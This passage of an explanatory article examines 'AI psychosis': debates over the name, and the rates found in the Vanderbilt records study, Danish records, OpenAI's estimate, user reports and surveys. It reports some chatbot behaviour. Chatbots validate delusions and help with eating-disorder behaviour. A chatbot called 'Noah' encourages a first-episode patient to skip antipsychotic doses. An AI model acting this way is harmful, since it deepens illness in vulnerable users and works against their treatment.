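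If that pattern holds, "delusions" is the more accurate word. But the evidence for it comes mostly from press stories and single case reports, and a reporter can describe a grand theory about the universe more easily than incoherent speech. The case reports don't all fit the pattern. Caldwell and Ho's patient was disorganised and kept drifting off the point, and they were unsure whether he had also heard things. Shah and Morrin's patient had no hallucinations, but his speech was pressured and his thoughts jumped between ideas.

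The Vanderbilt diagnoses also give some reason to think that the term "AI-associated delusions" may be too narrow. None of the 28 patients had delusional disorder, the diagnosis for people with lasting delusions and few other psychotic symptoms. Seven had schizophrenia, which usually involves more than delusions. This evidence is only indirect, because the study did not list each patient's symptoms, and a patient may hear voices that have nothing to do with the chatbot. But it suggests that cases in a hospital's records may look different from cases in a newspaper.

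The other objection is to "AI", or at least to putting it directly before "psychosis". Doctors say "steroid psychosis" when they think steroids caused it, so "AI psychosis" suggests that AI was the cause. The wording also tends to get stronger when other people repeat it. The Vanderbilt paper uses "AI psychosis", but Psychiatric News summarised it as a study of "AI-induced psychosis". Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, use the short form to mean "induced or -associated", which covers both causation and mere association. The Vanderbilt team's own wording became weaker, as the title of their preprint included "evidence of the new clinical phenomenon" and the published title did not.

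*An Echo Chamber of One* considers whether the phenomenon is new enough to deserve its own diagnosis. Morrin, one of its two lead authors, also co-wrote the case report on the man with the mushrooms. The paper gives several reasons for caution. Psychiatrists already record stresses that contribute to an episode, and they could record chatbot use in the same way. Existing diagnoses, such as ICD-11's acute and transient psychotic disorder, may describe some of these patients well. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* takes a similar position. Au Yeung and colleagues also worry about stigma, and that a dominant label could lead doctors to overlook other harms, such as a chatbot endorsing the distorted body image of someone with an eating disorder.

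A label can also change the people it describes, which philosophers call a looping effect. Someone who has read about AI psychosis, or had a chatbot suggest the term, may interpret his own confusion that way and tell his doctor, who writes it down. In a study that searches medical notes, the number of matching notes could therefore rise as the phrase becomes popular, even if the illness is no more common than before.

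The reasons for keeping some name are mainly practical. Doctors are more likely to ask about chatbots if they have heard of a problem that chatbots might cause. Au Yeung and colleagues compare it with gaming disorder, which became better known after the American manual listed a version of it for further study and the World Health Organization adopted it in 2018. Researchers at different hospitals need a shared term and criteria to compare their numbers. Regulators could collect reports as they do for the side effects of medicines, and a recognised problem puts more pressure on AI companies than scattered anecdotes. Patients and families may also find it easier to get help for something with a name. None of this requires recognising a new disease, and psychiatrists have long used categories that help in practice without being sure that each corresponds to a separate illness.

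The argument for treating these cases as different is that a chatbot's replies can add detail to a delusion. The nearest precedent is folie à deux, a rare condition in which one person takes on another's delusions. The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot holds no beliefs and the user supplies most of the material. The difference is a good reason to study these patients as a group, but it would justify a separate diagnosis only if they also differed in their symptoms, their recovery or the treatment they need. There is little evidence so far on any of these.

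"AI-associated psychosis" is probably the best available name for now. UCSF prefers it, and Au Yeung and colleagues chose it because it describes a connection without implying a cause. Using it would not make the Vanderbilt category neutral, however, because a rater who decides that the chatbot did harm is still making a causal judgement. Au Yeung and colleagues recommend that psychiatrists, AI researchers and people who have been through such episodes agree on a working definition through a formal consensus process. Such a group would be most useful if it produced a written rule for what counts as worsening.

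## "Rare": what 28 patients in 215,712 can and cannot tell us

Psychiatric News summed up the Vanderbilt result by calling AI psychosis "rare overall". Twenty-eight patients out of 215,712 is 0.013%, or about one in 7,700, so "rare" fairly describes what the team found in the notes. It's much less clear that AI psychosis is rare among people with psychosis, or among people who use chatbots.

### How far chance could move the number

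If Vanderbilt repeated the same 40 months with a new set of similar patients, the count would probably not be exactly 28 again. Statisticians usually model counts of rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, in which the typical random variation is the square root of the expected count, or about 5.3 for a count of 28. The exact 95% interval is about 19 to 40 cases, or between one in 11,600 and one in 5,300 patients.

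The large number of patients does little to narrow this range, because the relative uncertainty depends almost entirely on the number of cases. Twenty-eight cases among two million patients would give a lower rate with about the same relative uncertainty.

The interval accounts only for chance. The calculation assumes that the team found every case and that all 28 were genuine. If clinicians had recorded only half of the cases, the whole interval would be too low, and nothing in the calculation would show it.

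A single figure for 40 months also hides the marked rise in recent years that Лищук mentions. Cases appeared about once every four months before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 and about once a month afterwards, so the overall average understates the recent pace, whatever caused the increase. The 0.013% is the share of patients over the whole period, not a yearly rate. A patient who came once in January 2023, when few people had tried a chatbot, counts as much in the denominator as one who attended every week until 2026.

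### Choosing the denominator

Many of the 215,712 patients had no psychosis, and some had presumably never used a chatbot, so they could not have met the study's definition. Dividing the 28 patients by the whole group is a bit like dividing a hospital's skiing injuries by all its patients, including those who don't ski. The result would show a hospital manager how much of the workload comes from skiing, but it wouldn't measure the risk to skiers.

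Neither Psychiatric News nor Лищук reports how many of the 215,712 patients had a psychotic disorder, were in a first episode or used chatbots. The hospital could count those with a psychotic disorder from its diagnoses and, with more work, those in a first episode. It couldn't count chatbot users from the records, because nobody asked every patient about chatbots. The gap extends beyond Vanderbilt. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital, notes that estimates of how many patients use chatbots this way are largely absent. Surveys of the general population and of chatbot users put the share who use chatbots for mental health at roughly 25% to 50%.

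The table shows how much the choice matters. Except in the first and last rows, the denominators are invented for illustration.

| Denominator | Assumed size | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mental health patients | 215,712 (actual) | 28 | 0.013%, or 1 in 7,700 |
| Chatbot users, if half of all patients | 107,856 | 28 | 0.026%, or 1 in 3,900 |
| Chatbot users, if a quarter of all patients | 53,928 | 28 | 0.052%, or 1 in 1,900 |
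| Patients with psychosis, if 10% of all patients | 21,571 | 28 | 0.13%, or 1 in 770 |
| Patients with psychosis, if 5% of all patients | 10,786 | 28 | 0.26%, or 1 in 390 |
| First-episode patients, if there were 2,000 | 2,000 | 17 | 0.85%, or 1 in 118 |
| First-episode patients, if there were 500 | 500 | 17 | 3.4%, or 1 in 29 |
| Patients with psychosis and documented chatbot use | 45 (actual) | 28 | 62% |

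The Vanderbilt count is compatible with a problem that affects one in 7,700 patients in a general clinic and one in 29 in a service for first-episode patients. A psychiatrist in the general clinic could reasonably ignore it, but one who runs the first-episode service could not.

The 62% in the last row is the least trustworthy rate in the table, even though it requires no assumptions. It is the 28 patients in the AI psychosis group divided by 45, which is those 28 plus the 17 neutral users. A doctor has good reason to record a patient's chatbot use when it seems to be part of the illness, but little reason to record everyday use, such as asking for a recipe. Most patients with psychosis who used chatbots harmlessly are therefore probably missing from the 45.

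### A second count, from Denmark

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard had earlier done the study most similar to Vanderbilt's, in the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. They searched more than 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variants and misspellings generated with ChatGPT. Two of the researchers read the 181 matching notes and agreed on 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health.

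Thirty-eight in 53,974 is 0.07%, or one in 1,420, which is more than five times the Vanderbilt rate. Most of the difference probably comes from what the two teams counted. The Danish researchers included every kind of psychiatric harm, such as when a chatbot helps someone with an eating disorder count calories or gives a suicidal patient information about methods. They also required only that the chatbot may have contributed to the harm.

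Delusions were the main problem in 11 of the 38 Danish patients, a rate of one in 4,900, with a 95% interval from about one in 9,800 to one in 2,700. The Vanderbilt interval overlaps this one, so chance could explain the remaining difference. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because the Danish team also counted patients whose delusions were about a chatbot. The team also labelled each patient by the dominant problem, so someone with both mania and delusions might appear under mania.

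Two health systems on different continents produced similar figures, which is some evidence that the Vanderbilt number isn't just a product of one hospital's note-taking. But both teams relied on notes from routine care, which is partly why Olsen and colleagues warn against treating their own result as an incidence rate.

The Danish data also suggest how little doctors record about chatbot use. Only 126 of the 53,974 patients, or about one in 430, had a note containing any of the search terms. If Danish patients used chatbots even a tenth as often as the survey figures suggest, doctors left most of that use out of their notes. Harmful use probably comes up in appointments more often than harmless use, so the researchers may have missed a smaller proportion of the harm, though nobody knows how much smaller.

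### Cases the records would miss

The Vanderbilt study counted a patient only if the patient or a relative mentioned the chatbot, the clinician wrote it down, and the note contained a word the team searched for. The study could miss cases at each step.

Many clinicians had only recently begun asking patients about chatbots. Taylor, the Michigan psychiatrist, chairs his department and has treated psychosis for decades, but he had only just started asking when Gavin interviewed him after OpenAI published its 2025 estimates. Most of the Vanderbilt notes date from before then. Patients may also admit to using a chatbot without saying what they discuss with it. A man could tell his doctor that he uses ChatGPT for work but not that it confirms his belief that his brother is an impostor. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review on patients' use of language models, notes that in some reported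 cases the patient concealed only the content of the conversations.

The losses at each step multiply. Suppose that half of the affected patients mentioned the chatbot, half of their clinicians wrote it down, and half of those notes contained a searchable word and enough detail for the raters. The team would then have found one case in eight, so the 28 patients would represent 224 cases, or about one patient in 960. These fractions are guesses, but not unreasonable ones.

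People who never see a psychiatrist are missing from both the 28 and the 215,712. Their absence doesn't affect the rate among patients, but it matters a great deal to any estimate for the whole population. In *New research*, Aarhus University's press release on the Danish study, Østergaard says his team saw only "the tip of the iceberg" because it could identify only cases described in the records.

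Some people will reach care too late to be included in the study. The typical delay before treatment is 62.5 weeks, so a person who became psychotic in July 2025, shortly after the press reports began, would start treatment in September 2026, five months after the Vanderbilt search ended.

### Cases that may not belong

Errors could also have made the count too high, because a short note may present a coincidence as a cause. A man who is becoming psychotic may sleep badly, avoid his friends and talk to a chatbot until dawn because he is ill. His doctor may see that the conversations and the delusions increased at the same time and write that the chatbot is making him worse.

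Publicity makes such judgements more likely. By late 2025 a psychiatrist had almost certainly read about AI psychosis, and may have suspected a chatbot where two years earlier she would have blamed lack of sleep. Østergaard attributes part of the increase in the Danish notes to greater awareness among staff. He welcomes this because alert clinicians miss fewer cases, but they may also see a connection that isn't there.

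If the raters were wrong about seven of the 28 patients, the rate would fall to about one in 10,300, and if they were wrong about half, to one in 15,400. Removing false cases can lower the count by at most 28, but missed cases could add hundreds. The true rate among Vanderbilt's patients is therefore more likely to be above 0.013% than below it.

Even if the study missed many cases, AI psychosis is probably still rare among mental health patients in general. A rate of 1% would mean about 2,160 cases among the 215,712 patients, so the team would have had to miss nearly 99 of every 100.

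### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI can observe people who never visit a hospital. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Au Yeung and colleagues calculate that 0.07% of the 800 million people then using ChatGPT each week is about 560,000.

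This percentage matches the Danish study's only by coincidence. The Danish figure is the share of psychiatric patients with any documented harm over almost three years, while OpenAI's is the share of ordinary users who show certain signs in one week, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to them. A woman with long-standing schizophrenia who tells ChatGPT that her neighbours control her thoughts could be among the 0.07% even if ChatGPT replies exactly as a psychiatrist would wish.

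One would expect many ChatGPT users to show signs of psychosis or mania even if the chatbot had no effect on their health. If 800 million people developed psychosis at the rates NIMH gives for the general population, between 120,000 and 800,000 of them would become ill each year, and others would already have been ill for years. ChatGPT's users may be healthier or less healthy than average, but half a million of them showing these signs is not evidence that the product made them ill.

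The estimate may also be inaccurate as a count of signs. OpenAI cautions that the figure could change materially as the methods improve, and a footnote explains why rare conditions are hard to measure. Suppose a condition affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. Among a million people, the test correctly flags 99 of the 100 who have the condition. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or about 10,000, so only about one flagged person in 100 is sick.

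OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but it gives no error rates for the 0.07%. The system might flag someone writing a horror story in the first person and miss a man who calmly describes his delusion of being on a secret mission. Au Yeung and colleagues add that the figure doesn't distinguish psychosis from AI-associated delusions. The same person can also show signs in more than one week, so multiplying 560,000 by 52 would not give a yearly total.

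So OpenAI's 0.07% is better used as a rough indication of how many people in possible psychosis or mania are talking to ChatGPT than as evidence that Vanderbilt, with its 0.013%, missed four cases out of five. If even a small fraction of those people receive replies that make them worse, hospitals still have many cases to find.

### Reports from people who were harmed

Some of the people who never appear in hospital records have described their experiences to the Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal. It collected accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 of them in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. Ninety-five came from people who said a chatbot had harmed their own mental health, and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

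Pairs of clinicians read each account and found clear signs of delusional beliefs in 102, or 55% of the reports. That percentage does not measure a chatbot user's chance of becoming deluded, because people filled in the form when they believed something had gone wrong. Millions of others who used ChatGPT for tasks such as planning a holiday had no reason to visit the site. Morrin and colleagues say they did not intend to estimate prevalence and describe the reports as an early safety signal. Regulators treat voluntary reports of a medicine's side effects in much the same way. Such reports can show that a problem deserves investigation, but calculating a rate also requires the number of people who took the medicine.

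Even the count of 102 is uncertain. The paired raters agreed on whether delusions were present in 70.8% of accounts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.52, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A third rater settled the disagreements, but nobody could verify a diagnosis. The chatbot clearly validated the person's beliefs in only 50 of the 102 accounts. It's therefore hard to say how many of these people the Vanderbilt raters would have put in the AI psychosis group.

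The reports still help to explain why records might miss cases. Loss of insight, when a person does not recognise that they are ill, was about 38 percentage points more common in accounts written by others than in first-hand ones. Morrin and colleagues point out that people in an acute delusional episode may not recognise or report their experiences as delusions. The difference may also arise because accounts by others describe more severe illness. If the first explanation is right, a hospital that relies on patients to mention chatbots will miss some of the sickest patients.

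Most of the 86 reports that dated the start of the harm put it between April and September 2025. Treatment usually starts after a delay, so many people who fell ill in those months would not have seen a psychiatrist by the time the Vanderbilt search closed.

### The wave that never came

John Torous specialises in treating psychosis at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. He told the *Harvard Gazette* that after reading about AI psychosis in the news, he expected a wave of such patients in his clinic, but the *Gazette* reported that the wave never came. He said the general consensus in his field is that people are not arriving at hospital saying AI caused their illness.

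This is evidence against the more alarming press coverage. If chatbots were causing psychosis on the scale of a powerful new street drug, emergency departments would have noticed. It is weaker evidence against a smaller effect. Vanderbilt's 28 cases in 40 months are about one every six weeks at a medical centre with more than 200,000 mental health patients, so a single psychiatrist there could easily have seen none. Torous's experience is roughly what one would expect from the Vanderbilt figure, and it would probably have been much the same if the true rate were three times higher.

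His test is also demanding, since few people with a delusion arrive at hospital with a theory of what caused it. A man who believes that ChatGPT has revealed his divine mission will talk about the mission. Torous uses "very rare" to describe a chatbot acting as the catalyst, and he thinks the other roles are more common. Vanderbilt had three catalyst cases, or one in 72,000 patients.

*Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, in Becker's Behavioral Health, mentions a Vanderbilt psychologist who saw seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. That is a quarter as many as the records search found across the whole centre in 40 months. Such patients may be concentrated in a few specialist clinics. It is also possible that this psychologist asks about chatbots and most colleagues do not, in which case the search missed many cases. Some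 of the seven may also have lacked the diagnosis that the study required.

The same article describes a forensic psychiatrist in California who, in one year, evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies. She judged that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes. That is nearly 7%, about 500 times the Vanderbilt rate, but courts send forensic psychiatrists people whose mental state is already in question. Anecdotes from Boston, Nashville and California can all be accurate because each clinician sees a different group of people.

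### Why a small rate can still mean many people

Researchers could avoid some of these selection problems by tracking everyone in a defined population. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the report on the man who had taken mushrooms, calls for long-term studies of this kind to establish how often chatbots harm mental health. Researchers could, for example, check a register of new psychosis diagnoses for a rise after chatbots became popular. This could reveal a large effect, but a modest one might be impossible to detect.

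Suppose, for illustration, that chatbots cause one extra case of psychosis a year for every 100,000 users. If everyone in a region with Central Denmark's population used them, that would mean 14 extra cases a year. At NIMH's rates, the region would already have 210 to 1,400 new cases a year, and chance alone would often change that total by more than 14 from one year to the next.

A country of 60 million would have 600 extra cases on top of 9,000 to 60,000. Statisticians could probably detect that increase, but they would struggle to separate it from changes in drug use, migration or the way doctors diagnose psychosis. They would also have to allow for some age groups taking up chatbots faster than others.

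A register of new cases would not count a man with schizophrenia who relapses after a month of conversations with a chatbot, even though he has been seriously harmed. Researchers would also need to track relapses and hospital readmissions, and to know which patients had been using chatbots.

Morrin and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at 900 million people a week. At the same made-up rate of one extra case per 100,000 users a year, 9,000 more people worldwide would develop psychosis each year. A clinic that normally sees 100 new patients with psychosis a year would see between one and seven more, depending on how common psychosis already was in its area.

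## "Most common in first-episode patients": a share of cases, not yet a risk

First-episode patients made up 17 of the 28 AI psychosis cases at Vanderbilt, or 61%. That share alone can't show that they are more likely than other patients to develop AI psychosis, because it leaves out all the first-episode patients who had no trouble with a chatbot. They may still be at higher risk, as Dolan suggested in a headline saying they "may be most vulnerable". Лищук ended his article with a similar thought about the early phase of psychotic illness.

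### Share and risk

The share is the fraction of AI psychosis cases that occur in first-episode patients, while the risk is the fraction of first-episode patients who develop AI psychosis. For example, right-handed people probably suffer about 90% of kitchen burns because about 90% of people are right-handed, but a right-handed cook may be in no more danger than a left-handed one.

To work out the risk at Vanderbilt, researchers would need to know how many of the centre's patients with psychosis were in a first episode. The accounts of the study don't give that number, so the following example uses invented figures.

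If Vanderbilt had treated 10,000 patients with psychosis during the study, 1,500 of them in a first episode, the risk of AI psychosis would be 17 in 1,500 (1.13%) for first-episode patients and 11 in 8,500 (0.13%) for the others, or almost nine times as high for first-episode patients. If 6,000 of the 10,000 had been in a first episode, first-episode patients would still make up 61% of the cases, but the risks would be 17 in 6,000 and 11 in 4,000. Both are about 0.28%, so being in a first episode would make almost no difference to the risk.

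| First-episode patients among 10,000 with psychosis (invented) | Risk in a first episode | Risk for other patients | Ratio of the risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.70% | 0.12% | 13.9 |
| 1,500 | 1.13% | 0.13% | 8.8 |
| 3,000 | 0.57% | 0.16% | 3.6 |
| 6,000 | 0.28% | 0.28% | 1.0 |
| 8,000 | 0.21% | 0.55% | 0.4 |

The total of 10,000 has no effect on the last column, which depends only on the mix of patients:

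ratio of the risks = (17 ÷ 11) ÷ (first-episode patients ÷ other patients)

First-episode patients made up 61% of the cases, so their risk would equal that of other patients with psychosis only if they also made up 61% of everyone with psychosis, which would be unusual. A person has only one first episode but may live with schizophrenia for decades afterwards, so in most general psychiatric services patients with earlier episodes should outnumber new ones. A specialist clinic for early psychosis would raise the share of first-episode patients, but probably not to 61% across a whole medical centre. First-episode patients at Vanderbilt therefore probably did have a higher rate of recorded AI psychosis than other patients with psychosis, but the published figures are not enough to work out how much higher.

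Chance adds to the uncertainty. The confidence interval for the share is about 42% to 76%, so the ratio in the example with 1,500 first-episode patients could be anywhere from about 4 to about 18. Even with a ratio of nine, the absolute risk would be low, since one in 88 first-episode patients in that example had AI psychosis in their records.

### What the comparison groups add

The two comparison groups offer a rough substitute for the missing number. Epidemiologists often can't count everyone in a population, so they sample people without the condition and check how many have the characteristic they are studying. They usually express the result as an odds ratio.

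Odds compare the number of people who have a characteristic with the number who don't. The odds of being in a first episode were 17 to 11, or 1.55, in the AI psychosis group and 3 to 14, or 0.21, among the neutral users. Dividing 1.55 by 0.21 gives an odds ratio of about 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 31. Among the patients with AI-themed delusions, the odds were 8 to 20, or 0.40. Dividing 1.55 by 0.40 gives an odds ratio of about 3.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 11.8.

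This is the same calculation as in the invented example, but with a comparison group in place of the hospital's other patients. If the patients with AI-themed delusions were typical of all Vanderbilt patients with psychosis, about 29% of that population would be in a first episode, and first-episode patients would have roughly four times the risk of the others. If the neutral users were typical of patients with psychosis who use chatbots, first-episode patients who use chatbots would have about seven times the risk of the other chatbot users with psychosis.

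Of the patients with AI psychosis, 60.7% were in a first episode, against 17.6% of the comparison group, so they were about 3.4 times as likely to be in one. The 7.2 is an odds ratio, and it would be a mistake to report it as "seven times as likely". An odds ratio is further from 1 than the ratio of two percentages, and the difference is large when the characteristic is as common as this one.

Both intervals lie above 1, so chance alone does not explain the difference very well, but they are also extremely wide. The comparison with neutral users is compatible with odds anywhere from less than twice as high to 31 times as high. If the raters had classified one more neutral user as a first-episode patient, making four of 17 instead of three, the odds ratio would have dropped from 7.2 to 5.0.

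The bigger problem is that neither group is likely to be typical, since every patient in them had a note that mentioned AI. A note that a patient with psychosis uses ChatGPT for recipes may well come from a therapist or nurse who has known him for years and talks with him about his daily life. If so, the neutral group would contain too few new patients, and the 7.2 would be too high.

The raters could also see in the same notes how new the illness was. A rater may connect the psychosis to the chatbot conversations when both began recently, but attribute the same conversations to usual symptoms in a man who has had schizophrenia for 20 years. This would raise the share of first-episode patients in the AI psychosis group even if chatbots had harmed both kinds of patient equally.

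### Sheffield's explanation

Sheffield has a plausible account of why first-episode patients might be especially vulnerable. She told Psychiatric News that psychosis is "confusing and odd" as it starts to develop, and that people in this state are "hungry for answers". Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. People in early psychosis look for explanations of what is happening to them.
2. They often take their questions to a chatbot.
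3. The chatbot's answers tend to strengthen a delusional explanation.
4. All this is more true of a first episode than of later ones.

The evidence for the first premise is fairly good, and some of it is older than ChatGPT. *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis*, a literature review, describes a study of the Google searches that 20 people made before their first hospital stay for psychosis. Three-quarters had searched for information about mental health, and three-quarters had typed in queries that included their delusions. The sample is small, and people who agree to share their search history are unusual, but the finding is close to what Sheffield describes.

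In simulations by Yeung and colleagues, chatbots reinforced subtle delusions more readily than openly stated ones. This gives the third premise some support, because beliefs in early psychosis are often still tentative.

The claim that first-episode patients are "especially vulnerable" depends on the fourth premise, which has the least support. The premise is still reasonable. A student who half suspects that strangers are exchanging glances about her can be persuaded either way. A man who has been certain for ten years that his neighbours control his thoughts can hardly become more certain, and he has probably heard a doctor's explanation, even if he rejects it.

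But relapses can be confusing too. A woman who has been well for two years and starts noticing hidden meanings in advertisements may want answers just as much as she did the first time. Another study in the search-data review, by Aref-Adib and colleagues, found that people with psychosis commonly look for mental health information online, and it wasn't confined to first episodes. Sheffield's account would also apply to many of these patients.

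### A survey of young adults at risk

The best evidence on the second premise comes from a survey unconnected to Vanderbilt. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) analysed 952 responses from Americans aged 18 to 25, collected in July 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

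The participants answered 21 questions about experiences that sometimes precede psychosis and rated how much each one distressed them. Buck and Maheux put the 267 people who scored 20 or more in an "elevated risk" group. That is 28% of the sample, far more than will ever develop psychosis. A high score only makes it more likely that a clinician who interviewed the person would find them at clinical high risk.

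People in the elevated-risk group were no more likely than the others to have tried generative AI, but those who had tried it used it more often. Twenty-two percent of the elevated-risk users used chatbots several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the low-risk users (odds ratio 2.6, interval 1.7 to 3.8). They were also about twice as likely to start six or more conversations in a day. Their sessions were not clearly longer, although the abstract lists time spent among the differences.

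The elevated-risk users were also more attached to the chatbots. Among them, 46.5% regarded AI as a therapist and 50.6% as a friend, compared with 22.0% and 28.9% of the low-risk users.

This doesn't quite match Sheffield's description of people eager for answers. The psychosis-risk score correlated at 0.33 with using AI for emotional support but only 0.14 with using it for learning and exploration, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People at risk seem to differ from their peers more in wanting comfort than in wanting information. The two may be hard to separate, since someone who asks a chatbot why people are watching him probably wants both.

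Buck and Maheux also wrote 16 statements about delusion-like experiences involving AI, and asked people how far they agreed. Elevated-risk users agreed more often with every one. Some of the results were:

| Statement, paraphrased | Elevated risk | Low risk | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives me facts about how others are working to harm me | 17.0% | 3.1% | 6.3 (3.6–11.2) |
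| I have found hidden truths about the world through AI | 17.8% | 3.6% | 5.8 (3.4–9.9) |
| AI has shown me how others try to control what I do | 25.3% | 6.1% | 5.2 (3.4–8.1) |
| AI helps me understand secret messages meant only for me | 24.1% | 6.9% | 4.3 (2.8–6.5) |
| AI is basically an attempt by powerful people to control the world | 30.7% | 14.7% | 2.6 (1.8–3.7) |

Part of this association comes from similarities between the questions. Someone who is generally suspicious will score highly on a questionnaire about suspicious thoughts and on one about suspicious thoughts involving AI, whatever a chatbot has told them. Buck and Maheux acknowledge some overlap. Careless answers may also have contributed. Buck and Maheux removed 44 people who failed an attention check, but 42 of the remaining people in the low-risk group agreed that AI helps them understand secret messages meant only for them.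 That would be a very strange belief for someone with few symptoms, so some of them probably misread the statement or clicked without thinking.

Still, the survey has two advantages over the Vanderbilt records. Buck and Maheux asked everyone the same questions, so the results don't depend on what a doctor happened to write down. And all the participants were between 18 and 25, so the differences can't be due to young people using chatbots more than older people do.

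The survey supports the idea that young people with early symptoms often bring those symptoms to a chatbot. It can't show whether the chatbot made them worse, because Buck and Maheux questioned each person only once. They also didn't compare first episodes with later ones. Participants only had to be the right age and live in the United States, so some may already have had a psychotic episode.

### A first-episode patient and "Noah"

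*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a case of chatbot use during a first episode. The patient, a 19-year-old man who had previously seen a school counsellor for social anxiety, entered a first-episode programme because he had become withdrawn and was behaving oddly. He believed that online media contained coded messages guiding him on a mission, and he avoided drinking water in case it dissolved them.

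His doctors prescribed the antipsychotic paliperidone. Six weeks later he had improved only a little, and his parents said he was becoming more secretive. He used to spend a few hours on games and social media, but now he spent most evenings alone with a chatbot.

A peer-support worker who had gained the man's trust learned that he called the chatbot Noah and described it as "the only person that understands me". When he raised worries about his medicine, Noah repeatedly agreed with his belief that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. The team switched him to a long-acting injection so that he no longer had to decide every day whether to take a pill. They also explained how chatbots work and agreed with him on limits to his use. Over about three months he became less convinced of his delusions, and he complained that the chatbot had misled him about the medication.

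His story partly fits Sheffield's account, since he was young and early in his illness, and had made a chatbot his main confidant. Taylor also told Gavin that he is especially concerned about lonely young people who come to think a chatbot is their only friend, and this man's situation was similar. But he already had delusions before his chatbot use increased. The clearest harm was that he missed doses of his medicine, and Palaniyappan and Krishnadas say that lack of insight could also have contributed to that. His recovery doesn't show how much the chatbot contributed, because he started the injections, cut down on the chatbot and joined a social anxiety group during the same period. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas call the account a vignette and include no chat transcript.

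The Vanderbilt raters might well have counted him as a case of AI psychosis but not as a first-episode patient, because his team discovered Noah at least six weeks after he first came to them. If Vanderbilt treated patients like him, the 61% figure is too low.

The opposite error is also possible. *Characterizing the spiral* points out that in most reported cases it is unclear whether the person had a new psychotic episode or a worsening of an undiagnosed illness.

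### Other explanations for the 61%

Even if first-episode patients had a higher rate of recorded AI psychosis, the reason could be that young people use chatbots more, rather than the one Sheffield gives. If 25-year-olds use chatbots much more than 50-year-olds, they will have more cases of every chatbot-related problem, and more of the 25-year-olds will be in a first episode.

The survey data give this explanation only moderate support. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) covers 5,119 American adults questioned in February 2026:

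| | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever use chatbots | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use them daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Use them for emotional support or advice | 20% | 13% | 4% | 2% |

Adults under 30 are barely more likely to use chatbots than people in their 30s and 40s, and no more likely to use them every day. The gap was wider earlier in the period the Vanderbilt study covers. In 2024, Pew Research Center found that 55% of adults under 30 and 41% of those aged 30 to 49 had used a chatbot, though it worded the question differently. Even between the youngest and oldest groups, ordinary use in 2026 differs less than threefold, which could explain a modest difference in risk but not a ninefold one.

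For emotional support, though, adults under 30 are five times as likely as those aged 50 to 64 to turn to chatbots. If confiding in a chatbot causes the harm, age could explain a good deal of why cases are most common in first-episode patients. How much would depend on the ages of Vanderbilt's other patients with psychosis. If most of them were in their 30s and 40s, the relevant ratio is only about 1.5.

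The neutral users are some evidence against the simplest age explanation. All of them used chatbots but only three were in a first episode, so simply using a chatbot can't explain why they differed from the AI psychosis group. Age could explain the difference only if younger patients used chatbots more heavily or for more personal things.

A different possibility is that doctors learn more about new patients. When someone arrives with psychosis for the first time, the team doesn't know the cause, so they ask about drugs, sleep, work and recent changes, and often interview the family. At a routine appointment with a patient they have treated for ten years, they may check only his symptoms and medication. Epidemiologists call the way cases are noticed and recorded "ascertainment", and here it could favour first episodes.

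Whether a doctor asks about chatbot use matters a great deal, because people seldom volunteer it. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Nineteen percent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor.

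Better histories of first-episode patients could, in principle, explain the whole difference between the AI psychosis group and the patients with AI-themed delusions. The two groups contain 56 patients, 25 of them in a first episode. If chatbots had made all 56 worse, but doctors had found this out for 68% of the first-episode patients and only 35% of the others, the study would still have counted 17 first-episode patients and 11 others in the AI psychosis group. The remaining patients would have ended up in the AI-themed group because their notes mentioned no chatbot.

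There are two reasons to doubt this extreme assumption. A fuller history should also uncover harmless chatbot use, which would have put more first-episode patients among the neutral users, unless doctors investigating a new psychosis mainly write down the chatbot use that worries them. Staff also have many more opportunities to mention a chatbot when a patient has had several years of appointments than when he is at his first assessment. The 19-year-old's team, for example, learned about Noah only after weeks of treatment.

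Patients with earlier episodes may also have some protection. Many of them take antipsychotics, and some have learned to recognise their symptoms. A woman who knows that hidden messages on television were a sign of her last relapse may ring her nurse when they return, instead of asking ChatGPT what they mean. If this is right, first-episode patients do face a higher risk, because they are untreated or inexperienced. A patient in his third episode who had stopped taking his medication might then be at nearly as much risk as a first-episode patient.

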